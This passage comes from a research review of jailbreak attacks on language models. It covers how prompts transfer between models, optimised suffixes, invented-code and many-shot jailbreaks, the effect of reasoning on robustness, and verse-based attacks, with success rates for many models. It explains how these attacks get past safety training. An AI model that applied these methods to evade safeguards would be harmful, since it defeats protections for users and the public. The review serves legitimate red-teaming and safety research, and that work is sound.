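The two explanations overlap, since being able to read an unusual cipher is itself a peculiarity of certain models. But they have different implications for safety, because a developer's next model may be able to read a cipher that its current one can't.

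Persona prompts may transfer more often than ciphers partly because they succeed more often overall, which would leave less for either explanation to account for. According to Angell, they were the most successful prompts overall. If persona prompts succeeded on some target for 40% of requests and ciphers for 4%, regardless of whether they had worked on the source, then 40% of the persona prompts that worked on the source would also work on the target, compared with 4% of the ciphers. Transfer would differ tenfold even though, by assumption, the prompts exploit nothing the models have in common. A fairer comparison would measure how much more likely a prompt is to succeed on the target if it has already succeeded on the source.

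After that correction, two more kinds of data would help decide between the explanations. Researchers could ask each target harmless questions in each cipher to find out which ciphers it can read, and they could label failed attacks as refusals or misreadings. If decoding is the problem, most failures will be misreadings, and the gap between personas and ciphers will shrink among targets that can read the cipher. If ciphers depend on other quirks of the source model, the gap will remain among those targets, and most failures will be refusals. Angell and colleagues have already generated the responses to be labelled, so only the harmless questions would require new runs. Researchers could also test the decoding explanation by varying the difficulty of an invented code.

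Prompts with implicit references use ordinary language, as persona prompts do, but the target model has to recover a hidden meaning, as it does with a cipher. Angell and colleagues used a collection of 33 strategies that predates Wu and colleagues' attack, so their results do not show whether these prompts transfer more like persona prompts or ciphers.

### Optimised prompts and preference-trained models

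Much of the belief that jailbreak prompts transfer easily comes from a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues. They optimised strings of text, often nonsensical, to jailbreak small open models when added to the end of harmful requests, and reported that the same strings also worked on commercial models.

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested this claim on 13 open models. Six of these (two sizes of Llama-2 Chat, two of Gemma and two versions of Starling-7B) had undergone preference optimisation for safety. The other seven, which included Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had learned to refuse only by imitating example responses. Meade and colleagues optimised three strings on each of three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. For each target model, they measured how much the strings raised the attack success rate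 on 25 harmful requests.

For all six preference-trained models, the average increase was close to zero, even though the test favoured the attack by using the same 25 requests on which the researchers had optimised the strings. Results were mixed for the other seven models, which had no preference training. Strings from the Vicuna models worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, for instance, but OpenChat-3.5 was an exception and was hard to attack.

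Meade and colleagues found the same pattern with two other search methods, one of which produces fluent text. Fluency alone is therefore not enough to make a prompt transfer, and it may not fully explain why persona prompts do so well.

Optimising strings directly on the preference-trained models did not help much. Some strings barely worked even on their source model. On Llama-2 13B Chat, the average increase was four percentage points. Strings also did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 Chat. This does not clearly contradict the idea that similar models share vulnerabilities, because Angell and colleagues expect transfer only when a prompt also works well on its source model, and many of these strings were weak. Meade and colleagues also did not measure how similar the two models were.

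When Meade and colleagues used the 2023 setup of Zou and colleagues, including its keyword-based judge, they got similar results on the four models that both studies covered. They found no transfer to Llama-2 7B Chat, for which Zou and colleagues had not reported a result. The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because the later one included more models with thorough safety training.

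Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, concluded that adversarial strings transfer poorly because they overfit the source model's parameters. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* instead treats their transfer as well established and identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with it. Both views could be right if transfer is common between some models and rare between others.

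It is less certain that preference optimisation itself protects the six models. Several had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them, and their developers may have used more or better safety data. Meade and colleagues also generated only one short response to each input, always taking the most likely next token, so they would have missed prompts that succeed only occasionally.

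### Attacks on text and attacks on representations

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 models that accept both images and text. Images optimised to jailbreak particular models worked on those models but hardly ever on others.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers depends on where it takes place. An attack on the text can transfer because all models can receive the same text. An attack on a model's internal representations uses numbers that may have no comparable meaning in another model. They argue that image attacks are more like the second kind, because each model converts images into its own internal representations.

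They proved this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second network has the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. *Q* cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both equally. But adding a fixed list of numbers δ to the representation changes the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ, which are usually different.

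For example, suppose one network represents an input as (3, 1) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. A second network stores the same two numbers in reverse order, with representation (1, 3) and weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Adding (2, 0) to both representations raises the first network's output to 5 but leaves the second's at 3, because the number that changed has a weight of 0 in the second network.

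Gupta and colleagues showed that when the representation is randomly rotated, the strongest attack on the first network is as likely to reduce the harm to the second as to increase it. The size of the effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(π*H*)) times that on the first, where *H* is the number of values in the representation. For Llama-3 8B, where *H* = 4,096, this is just over 1%.

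Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on those they had attacked, or slightly less well, while changes to internal representations rarely transferred. They then tested eight language models in three groups, attacking each model five times with learned numbers that bypass the ordinary text input. These attacks made the attacked models more harmful but had almost no effect on other models unless their representations were closely aligned.

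Finally, Gupta and colleagues optimised text on two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and were apparently higher when the target was built on the same language model as the sources. Attacking the text makes transfer possible, but how often it happens depends on the models. The theoretical proof guarantees perfect transfer only because its two networks behave identically, which is never true of two separately trained language models. The language-model experiment also lacked a text attack on the same eight models, so Gupta and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones from Zou and colleagues, which came from other models.

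Their argument is compatible with Angell and colleagues' claim that similar representations help text prompts to transfer, because the two studies mean different things by similarity. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so every instruction keeps the same neighbours and the similarity by Angell and colleagues' measure is a perfect 1. An internal attack would still almost certainly fail on the rotated model, because it also needs the actual numbers in the representations to match. For text prompts, shared neighbours suggest that two models group texts in similar ways, which could well make them respond alike to the same prompt.

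### Open models, strongly aligned models and closed models

Gemma 2B and 7B appear in both Angell and colleagues' study and Meade and colleagues', which makes the results easier to reconcile. A model can have a high AUROC and still resist almost every optimised string, because a high AUROC only requires that the few prompts that succeed on that model also tend to be strong on the source. Most of the 33 strategies were not automatically optimised strings. Angell and colleagues also gave each model ten chances to comply with each prompt rather than one.

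The studies suggest that, among open models with up to 70 billion parameters, a prompt that works reliably on one model is more likely than other prompts to work on a model with similar representations. They also suggest that persona prompts are the most likely to transfer. Most prompts may still fail to transfer, and Angell said that the overall success rate in his study was quite low. A model to which optimised strings almost never transfer may still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as persona prompts, because it may have learned to resist only strange suffixes.

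No one knows how far these findings apply to the closed models of 2026. The open models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and outsiders cannot calculate the similarity measure for a closed model because they lack access to its representations. Meade and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only for completeness and drew no firm conclusions from the results, because OpenAI might have blocked known strings or added filters without announcing it. A proper test would take a fixed set of prompts that work on open models, send them unchanged to current closed models, and record whether each failure came from a refusal, a filter, or the model misreading the prompt. Developers have the access needed to distinguish these causes, and they could also test whether similarity predicts the results.

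## Does better in-context learning make a model easier to jailbreak?

Wu and colleagues' comparison of larger and smaller models could not isolate the effect of in-context learning. A study can avoid this problem by keeping the model the same and changing how much it has to learn from the prompt. Huang, Li and Tang did this in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024). They taught models an invented code by example, then sent them harmful requests in that code.

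The codes were random, so no model could have learned them in training, whereas GPT-4 had evidently learned the standard encoding that Wei and colleagues used in their tests. Huang and colleagues could also adjust the difficulty in small steps, from nearly plain English to codes that even the strongest model could not use.

### Success peaks between easy and hard codes

The most detailed measurements are for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two of the cheaper models in the study. At each level of difficulty, Huang and colleagues tried 35 harmful requests in up to six codes each, and counted a request as a success if any of the codes worked. On both models, the success rate rose with difficulty to a peak, then fell to zero.

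GPT-4o-mini also sorted the failures into types. Canned refusals opened with a stock apology. Incoherent responses were jumbled or endlessly repeated text. Unhelpful responses were short and lacked substance, usually repeating the input and offering to help. Refusals were common with easy codes and disappeared as the codes got harder, while incoherent and unhelpful responses went from rare to common.

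In the earlier example, an assistant declines questions about cakes. If a code changes only a few letters, the assistant can read a coded question about sponge cake and declines it, as it would in English. If the code is too hard, the assistant produces gibberish. At some difficulty in between, it understands the question and answers it instead of declining.

A success rate alone doesn't show which side of the peak a model is on. Two codes might each succeed for 20% of requests, but the model might refuse most of the rest in the first code and be unable to read them in the second. If the developer's next model is better at learning codes, both will be easier for it, so it will probably refuse more requests in the first and answer more in the second. For an attacker who can choose the difficulty, only the height of the peak matters.

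Huang and colleagues measured how well models could use the codes by asking them coded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell steadily as the codes got harder. The questions are harmless, so refusals are unlikely to explain the decline. But these prompts included ten coded questions with correct answers, which the jailbreak prompts lacked, so the models may have handled the codes somewhat better in this test than in the jailbreak attempts.

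### Is the peak higher for stronger models?

Huang and colleagues plotted each model's attack success rate against its MMLU accuracy in the same codes. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, both rise at first as the codes get easier. The success rate then peaks and falls because of refusals, while accuracy keeps rising. In each family, the stronger model had a higher peak success rate and kept more of its accuracy at that peak. Huang and colleagues infer that a stronger model is easier to jailbreak in this way and would also give more competent harmful answers.

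For the Gemini models, by contrast, the success rate kept rising as the codes got easier. Perhaps these models refused too few of the lightly coded requests for a decline to appear.

With 35 requests, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of nearly eight points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 11 points. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve through several levels of difficulty, which makes the peaks somewhat more certain. But their larger tests, which used a code difficulty chosen for each model, give less support to the claim about stronger models.

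| Model | 320 HarmBench requests | 50 AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 66% |

Confused responses are unlikely to have inflated these figures, because people checked every response the automatic judge marked as harmful and removed those it had misjudged.

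Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable model on HarmBench, but Claude 3 Opus was slightly less vulnerable than the much weaker Haiku. On AdvBench, however, attacks on Opus succeeded on 94% of requests within six codes per request, while attacks on Haiku took 21 codes to reach 92%. GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini on both sets. The 22-point gap between them on AdvBench is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

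Huang and colleagues note that they tested a later release of GPT-4o with stronger safety tuning. If that explains the gap, safety training more than offset any vulnerability that came with GPT-4o's greater ability.

### Overload or a gap in safety training?

Huang and colleagues propose "computational overload" as the reason a model answers a coded request that it would refuse in English. A model working in code has to translate, compose an answer and recognise harmful content all at once. When translation takes up more of its limited computation, the model gets worse at both composing the answer and recognising harm.

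They contrast this with mismatched generalisation, which would mean that safety training never taught the model to refuse requests in codes it learns from a prompt.

The difficulty curve fits both explanations, because a harder code takes more work to use and also looks less like English. An easy code leaves most of a request readable, so safety training on plain requests may still take effect. The fall in MMLU accuracy shows that the codes impair performance, as the overload explanation requires. But accuracy would also fall if the model misread a few words in each question while still being able to recognise harm.

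The explanations make different predictions about the cake assistant. If overload is the problem, the assistant should also answer a cake question in plain English while doing an equally demanding, unrelated task. Extensive practice in the code should restore its refusals, even if none of the practice texts mentions cakes, because decoding would take less effort.

If the problem is a gap in safety training, the assistant should refuse the plain question whatever else it is doing. Practice on unrelated texts should make no difference, or even make the problem worse by helping the assistant read harder codes. Training on coded cake questions paired with refusals should help. Huang and colleagues' difficulty curve is not enough to decide between these predictions, but a developer could test them on a small model with a harmless forbidden subject.

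### Learning from hundreds of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found a more direct link between jailbreaks and the speed of in-context learning in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a study led by Anthropic. They tested an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with a handful of examples but worked consistently with a few hundred.

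The researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful responses, which reveals changes even when the attack almost never succeeds. For *n* examples, the results followed a power law:

average of −log *P*(harmful response) = *Cn*^−α + *K*

A lower value means the harmful response is more probable. *C* reflects how improbable the response is at the start, α is how fast the model learns from the examples, and *K* is the floor the curve approaches as *n* grows.

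Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, followed curves of the same form. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a higher α and needed fewer examples for the attack to succeed. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, suggests that better in-context learning may explain this effect of size. The evidence is stronger than Wu and colleagues' because Anil and colleagues measured the speed of learning rather than inferring it from size.

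Safety training raised *C* but left α almost unchanged, even when the researchers trained a model specifically to resist this attack. If *K* is zero, bringing the average down to a level *L* takes (*C*/*L*)^(1/α) examples. Doubling *C* therefore multiplies the number of examples by 2^(1/α), which is four if α is 0.5 but only two if α is 1, so the same increase in *C* protects a model less if it learns faster.

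Different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, and the power law isn't the only formula that fits. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives another by treating the model as an ideal learner that updates its beliefs with each example, and reports that this formula also predicts many-shot jailbreaking accurately.

The simplest learner of this kind multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a fixed amount with each example. Suppose the odds that an assistant will answer in rhyme are 1 to 1,000, and each rhyming example in the prompt doubles them. After ten examples, the odds are about even. If training first lowers the odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the user needs 20 examples to make them about even, so only ten more examples offset a thousandfold reduction in the odds.

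Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that change the prompt. When the prompt contained over 200 harmful examples, adding examples of refusals at the beginning reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The warnings rely on the model following instructions, which evidently could override what it had learned from the examples.

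Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, question whether the attack depends on learning from examples at all. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and on Llama-3.1 models so did meaningless text. Over part of the range, the attack succeeded less often with more examples, whereas in-context learning usually improves with them.

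A model can hardly learn from meaningless text that it should comply with harmful requests. Kim and colleagues argue that its safety behaviour instead becomes less consistent as the context gets longer. However, their main experiments also included an instruction designed to weaken the model's safeguards, and models mostly resisted when the researchers replaced that instruction with a safe one. Long filler may make a model more likely to obey an unsafe instruction, while hundreds of harmful examples may work without one. Both effects could be present in a long attack. Testing each kind of filler with each kind of instruction on Claude models would show how much each effect contributes.

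### Understanding can also lead to refusal

If the assistant is forbidden to answer questions about cake, it must work out that a question is about cake before it can recognise that the question is forbidden. Better in-context learning may therefore make a model safer, and the easy end of Huang and colleagues' difficulty curve is evidence for this.

Mistaken refusals also suggest that a model has to decode a coded request before it can become suspicious of it. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024), GPT-4o was most over-defensive in the two codes it decoded best. Gemini 1.5 Flash was over-defensive in 16% of cases in one code, but rarely in the others, which it mostly could not decode.

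GPT-OSS-120B's resistance to the implicit-reference attack in Fang and colleagues' tests may be another case of a model that understands and refuses.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of language models, in which one model imitated a human attacker and wrote jailbreak prompts for the other. More capable models were better attackers, but attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable model can therefore be harder to jailbreak for an attacker of fixed ability.

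This doesn't contradict the results with invented codes. Any target can usually read a prompt that imitates human persuasion, so a more capable target gains little from better decoding and may be better at recognizing the manipulation. A hard code works only if the target can decode it, so greater ability first makes the attack possible. As models improve, they can decode codes that were once too hard. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 can decode some codes that Haiku 4.5 cannot.

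### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This should help if overload is the problem, because the model can decode a request and then consider whether to answer it. But reasoning also enables models to read more codes, which could let more attacks through.

*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) compares the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on and off, using coded requests of increasing difficulty. With reasoning on, the peak in attack success moved to a harder level and rose above 65%. Reasoning seemed to help only at the easiest level. Better decoding would explain the shift to harder codes. The overload account doesn't easily explain the higher peak, unless the model used up the extra computation on decoding.

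OpenAI researchers saw a similar rise and fall in attack success when they varied the amount of reasoning. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a model answer an arithmetic problem with seven times the correct answer. The attack failed when the model did very little reasoning, probably because it could not follow the pattern in the attacker's examples. The attack succeeded with somewhat more reasoning and failed again with a great deal. Across the arithmetic tasks, the attack success rate generally fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

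For harmful requests, resistance to 35 known jailbreak methods increased almost steadily as the model reasoned more, but more reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that could revise its prompt up to 25 times. Zaremba and colleagues think this attacker worded requests so that the answers did not clearly break OpenAI's policy, even though the judge counted them as successes. If so, more reasoning could not have helped, because the problem was in how harm was defined.

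Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between. When the researchers tried the successful prompts on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

This second comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. The lowest level was tested on the 80 prompts found at the four higher levels, and the highest on those found at the four lower levels. If prompts found against a more resistant setting tend to be stronger, the lowest level had the harder test. Testing all five levels on the same prompts would remove the problem.

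Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found no clear benefit from longer reasoning when open models faced harmful requests. They tested 12 reasoning models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every limit. Longer reasoning did help models ignore instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B ignored them about 35% of the time with the shortest limit and 75% with the longest. The prompt in those tests explicitly told the model to ignore such instructions, so it had a clear rule to apply, as o1 had in the arithmetic tasks.

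Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) ranked 32 open models and found that the three safest, two versions of GPT-OSS and one of Qwen3-Next, were all reasoning models. These models ranked safest even though the judge counted a response as unsafe if harmful content appeared only in the reasoning, and Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that longer reasoning contains such content more often. But models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 were less safe than the models they started from. The ability to reason evidently does not make a model safe by itself, and the developer's safety training may explain much of the ranking.

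Comparing a single model with reasoning on and off avoids that difficulty, and the results are less encouraging. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the safety rate of Qwen3-8B under attack was 52.0% with reasoning and 75.6% without. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models with and without reasoning on harmful and harmless requests. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome either way. Reasoning made three of the models more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, and none improved on both kinds of request.

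Ri and colleagues could also usually predict from a model's internal state, before any visible reasoning, whether it would refuse. But they studied refusal in general and did not focus on jailbreak prompts. When a prompt is coded and the model has to decode it step by step, the model may not recover the request until well into its reasoning, so the decision whether to refuse could come later.

Some attacks target the reasoning process itself, and more reasoning effort does not reliably prevent them. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS was no more robust at higher effort settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded more often at low effort than at minimal or high effort. This might be another case of attack success peaking at a middle setting, but it is based on only 50 requests.

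*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a hypothesis that could reconcile many of these results. It predicts that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and that already robust models gain the most. This would explain why reasoning helped o1 resist known jailbreak methods but did little to help Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist harder codes. Mismatched generalisation still matters under this hypothesis, because a model can reason its way to a refusal only if its safety training applies to what it has decoded.

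### What in-context learning explains beyond general capability

In-context learning best explains whether an attack that depends on it can work at all. Huang and colleagues kept each model's general knowledge and safety training fixed, and success still fell to zero when the code became too hard to learn, so general capability cannot explain that change within a single model. Anil and colleagues' curves also show that faster learning from examples can weaken a trained refusal sooner.

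Neither result explains why one model understands a request but refuses it, while another answers. Differences in safety training are at least as plausible an explanation as differences in learning ability, as the lower success rates of jailbreaks against GPT-4o suggest.

It is also unclear how much in-context learning contributes to differences between models. The larger Claude models learned faster from examples, but they were presumably more capable in other ways. A better test would compare models that have similar MMLU scores in plain English but lose different amounts of accuracy when the questions are in a new code. If the models that lose less are also vulnerable to harder codes, the likely reason would be their ability to learn from context. Huang and colleagues' measurements could be a starting point, but a convincing result would need many more models.

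Even that test would cover only learning from examples, which invented codes and many-shot prompts both involve. Implicit-reference prompts depend instead on the model resolving references, so these results do not confirm Wu and colleagues' explanation of their attack.

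## Are smaller models safer, or do they misread the prompt?

Verse is closer to an implicit-reference prompt than an invented code is, because the model gets no examples and has to infer the request from figurative language. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests in verse and sent them to 25 models from nine providers. They reported that smaller models resisted better than larger ones from the same provider, and suggested that the smaller models may not have understood the requests. If so, some of the smaller models' apparent safety comes from misreading the prompt and may disappear as developers improve the models.

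The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. They also had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a public benchmark with 12 categories of harm, into English verse. Every model received the same text and answered each prompt once, so differences between models could not come from rewriting or repeated attempts. Three open models judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. Averaged over the 25 models, the attack success rate was 62% for the hand-written poems. For the converted requests it was 43%, compared with 8% for the prose originals.

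### Does resistance fall with size?

The table shows attack success rates for six model families, smaller versions first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their commercial models, so the order of those models is based on their product names.

| Model | 20 hand-written poems | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
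| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70% | 11.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 7.8% | 65.8% |
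| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 9.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |

Of the 20 hand-written poems, GPT-5-nano complied with none, GPT-5-mini with one and GPT-5 with two. If two successes were distributed at random among the 40 responses from GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, both would come from GPT-5 about one time in four. The converted requests are much better evidence of a difference between the models. The gap between GPT-5-nano's 1.5% and GPT-5's 6.1% is six standard errors, and GPT-5-mini falls clearly between them. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 hardly differed on the prose versions, so the gap depends at least partly on the verse.

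Claude Haiku 4.5 also supports the claim. It complied with far fewer of the converted requests than the larger Claude models, and it was the only one of the 25 models that complied less often with requests in verse than with requests in prose. But Sonnet, the middle size, was more vulnerable than Opus on both sets.

The pattern does not hold in other families. GPT-OSS-20B complied with the converted requests 2.6 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 4 Scout complied more often than the larger Maverick, but the same gap was present in prose, and verse raised both models' rates by 38 points. The three Gemini models were within two points of each other on the converted requests, although results on the hand-written poems had suggested a steep rise with size. The two sets of prompts showed opposite trends for Qwen3. Bisconti and colleagues write that the Grok models also follow the pattern, but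 Grok 4 Fast, the lighter version, complied more often than Grok 4 on both sets.

A model's provider predicts its vulnerability better than its size does, as the researchers point out. On the converted requests, the average attack success rate ranged from 5% for Anthropic's models to 72% for DeepSeek's. By a simple calculation from the published rates, differences between providers account for about 95% of the variance among the 25 models, whereas nine arbitrary groups would account for about a third by chance. DeepSeek's models also complied with 85% to 95% of the hand-written poems, although they may have found the converted verse easier to read because another DeepSeek model had written it. Size cannot explain why Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 complied with 65% of the converted requests and Kimi K2 Thinking with 39%, since the two models are equally large.

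### Failing to decode, or refusing the unusual

Bisconti and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why small models might better resist jailbreak prompts written as poems, and say that both need further testing. One is that small models are worse at resolving metaphor, so they misread the poem and fail to decode the request. The other is that models with limited capacity refuse ambiguous or unusual-looking input as a precaution, whether or not they have understood it.

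Their results cannot separate refusals from misreadings, because the judges had only two labels, safe and unsafe. Given a poem about golden layers rising in the heat, the cake assistant might decline or just admire the image of warmth, and the judges would call either response safe. The study's scoring guide lists a vague comment on a poem's metaphors as an example of a safe response. That is reasonable for counting harmful answers, but the 98.5% of GPT-5-nano's responses that were judged safe could be any mixture of refusals and misreadings. Some multilingual studies avoid this problem by labeling misreadings separately.

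A little arithmetic shows how much misreading the decoding hypothesis needs. Let *u* be the share of prompts that a model understands, and *c* the share of those with which it complies. Then

success rate = *u* × *c*

If GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 have the same *c*, GPT-5-nano must understand only about a quarter as many of the poems as GPT-5 does. By the same reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 must understand about a ninth as many as Opus 4.1 does, which is hard to believe of a model as capable as Haiku 4.5.

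The requirement is less extreme if the poems that get past GPT-5's safety training are also the most obscure. GPT-5-nano could then understand most of the poems and misread mainly the 70 or so that GPT-5 complied with. A fair test of comprehension would therefore need poems as obscure as those, because average performance on easier poems could hide the difference between the models.

A third possible explanation is that the small model understood the poem, recognised the harm and declined. The large differences between providers make this plausible, since they suggest that safety training matters more than size.

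### A test with harmless poems

Relabelling the existing responses as refusals or misreadings would test the decoding hypothesis without any new runs. It would not separate cautious refusals from informed ones, because the two can read exactly alike. To separate them, researchers would need harmless poems that have the same form and are just as figurative, on topics such as baking or bicycle repair. If a larger model in the same family answers these poems correctly, the three explanations predict different responses from the small model.

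| Explanation | Small model on harmless poems | Small model on harmful poems |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to decode | Off-topic answers | Off-topic answers |
| Cautious fallback | Refusals | Refusals |
| Recognition of harm | Correct answers | Refusals |

Real results would probably reflect a mixture of explanations, but the proportions would show which one matters most for each model. *SpeechJBB* (2026) ran matched harmless prompts for spoken requests that switch between languages, so the method is practical.

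Two later studies by overlapping teams offer some indirect evidence. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) set harmful requests in stories and tested them on the same 25 models and one more. Size made little difference. The average success rate was 66% for small models and 72% for both medium and large ones. GPT-5-nano complied with 38% of the stories and GPT-5 with 43%.

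If GPT-5-nano refused whatever looked unusual, it should have tended to refuse the stories too, so this result is weak evidence against the cautious fallback. It fits the decoding hypothesis if stories are easier to decode than metaphors. But the stories also gave the model a task that looked legitimate, which may have weakened its safeguards in another way.

The researchers noticed that models which resisted the stories rarely named the harmful content. They inferred that the refusals may come from general caution rather than from recognising the attack. But a developer might also train a model to decline without explaining why, so a brief refusal is weak evidence that the model failed to detect the content.

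In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of Qwen3-14B as it processed AILuminate requests that DeepSeek-R1 had put into verse. The model complied with 47% of the requests in verse and 10% in prose. Together with the earlier figures for Qwen3, this suggests that vulnerability to verse rises from 14 to 32 billion parameters, then falls in the much larger Max. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran the 14B model with its reasoning switched off, while the earlier study used each provider's default settings.

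They also recorded the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token as it writes. A simple classifier using these patterns could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but it predicted which poems would get an unsafe answer with only 66% accuracy. The verse was on average more than three times as long as the prose, which may have made the form easy to detect. Even so, Qwen3-14B evidently processed the verse differently and still answered almost half of the requests, so processing an unusual prompt differently is not enough to make this model refuse.

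### Fifty-nine small models

The open models in the verse study all have at least 20 billion parameters. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models, which are much more likely to misread a prompt. The researchers compared 59 open models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and added two larger models as a baseline. They asked each model 70 harmful questions in 14 categories, first directly and then through 11 kinds of attack. They repeated the experiments five times and used a classifier to judge each response harmful or safe.

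The small models were not safer overall. Twenty-two of the 59 complied with more than half of the direct requests. In the StableLM 2 family, a 1.6B chat model complied with 76% of the direct requests and the 12B model with 19%.

Among the small models, size had almost no correlation with average attack success (+0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1), but it had a clear positive correlation with success for three attacks. Two of these wrap the request in a long text adjusted to the target model (+0.50 and +0.44), and the third leads up to the request over several turns of conversation (+0.41). Wang and colleagues report success rates up to 20% higher for larger models under attacks that depend on meaning, which they attribute to better comprehension.

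Meaning alone does not explain which attacks show the effect. Two other attacks use a second model to rewrite the request in ordinary language, so they surely depend on meaning too. Their correlations with model size were only +0.28 and +0.18, and neither was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The length and complexity of the prompt may matter more. The 59 models are also not 59 independent observations, because models in the same family share much of their training.

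Comparisons within a model family are more convincing. The table gives success rates for three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face.

| SmolLM2 version | Direct requests | One of the long-text attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 47% | 0% |
| 360M | 53% | 34% |
| 1.7B | 44% | 61% |

All three versions were about equally willing to answer a direct request, but the long text's success rate rose from 0% for the smallest to 61% for the largest. The attack over several turns succeeded 24% of the time on the smallest version and 40% on the largest. Safety training is unlikely to explain the smallest model's 0%, since that model answered almost half of the direct requests. It may have refused because the format was unusual, but given how many direct requests it answered, it more probably lost track of the request. MobiLlama-0.5B was similar, answering 53% of direct requests but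 only 1% in the attack over several turns. The same reasoning does not apply to GPT-5-nano, because it also refused or deflected nearly all requests written in prose.

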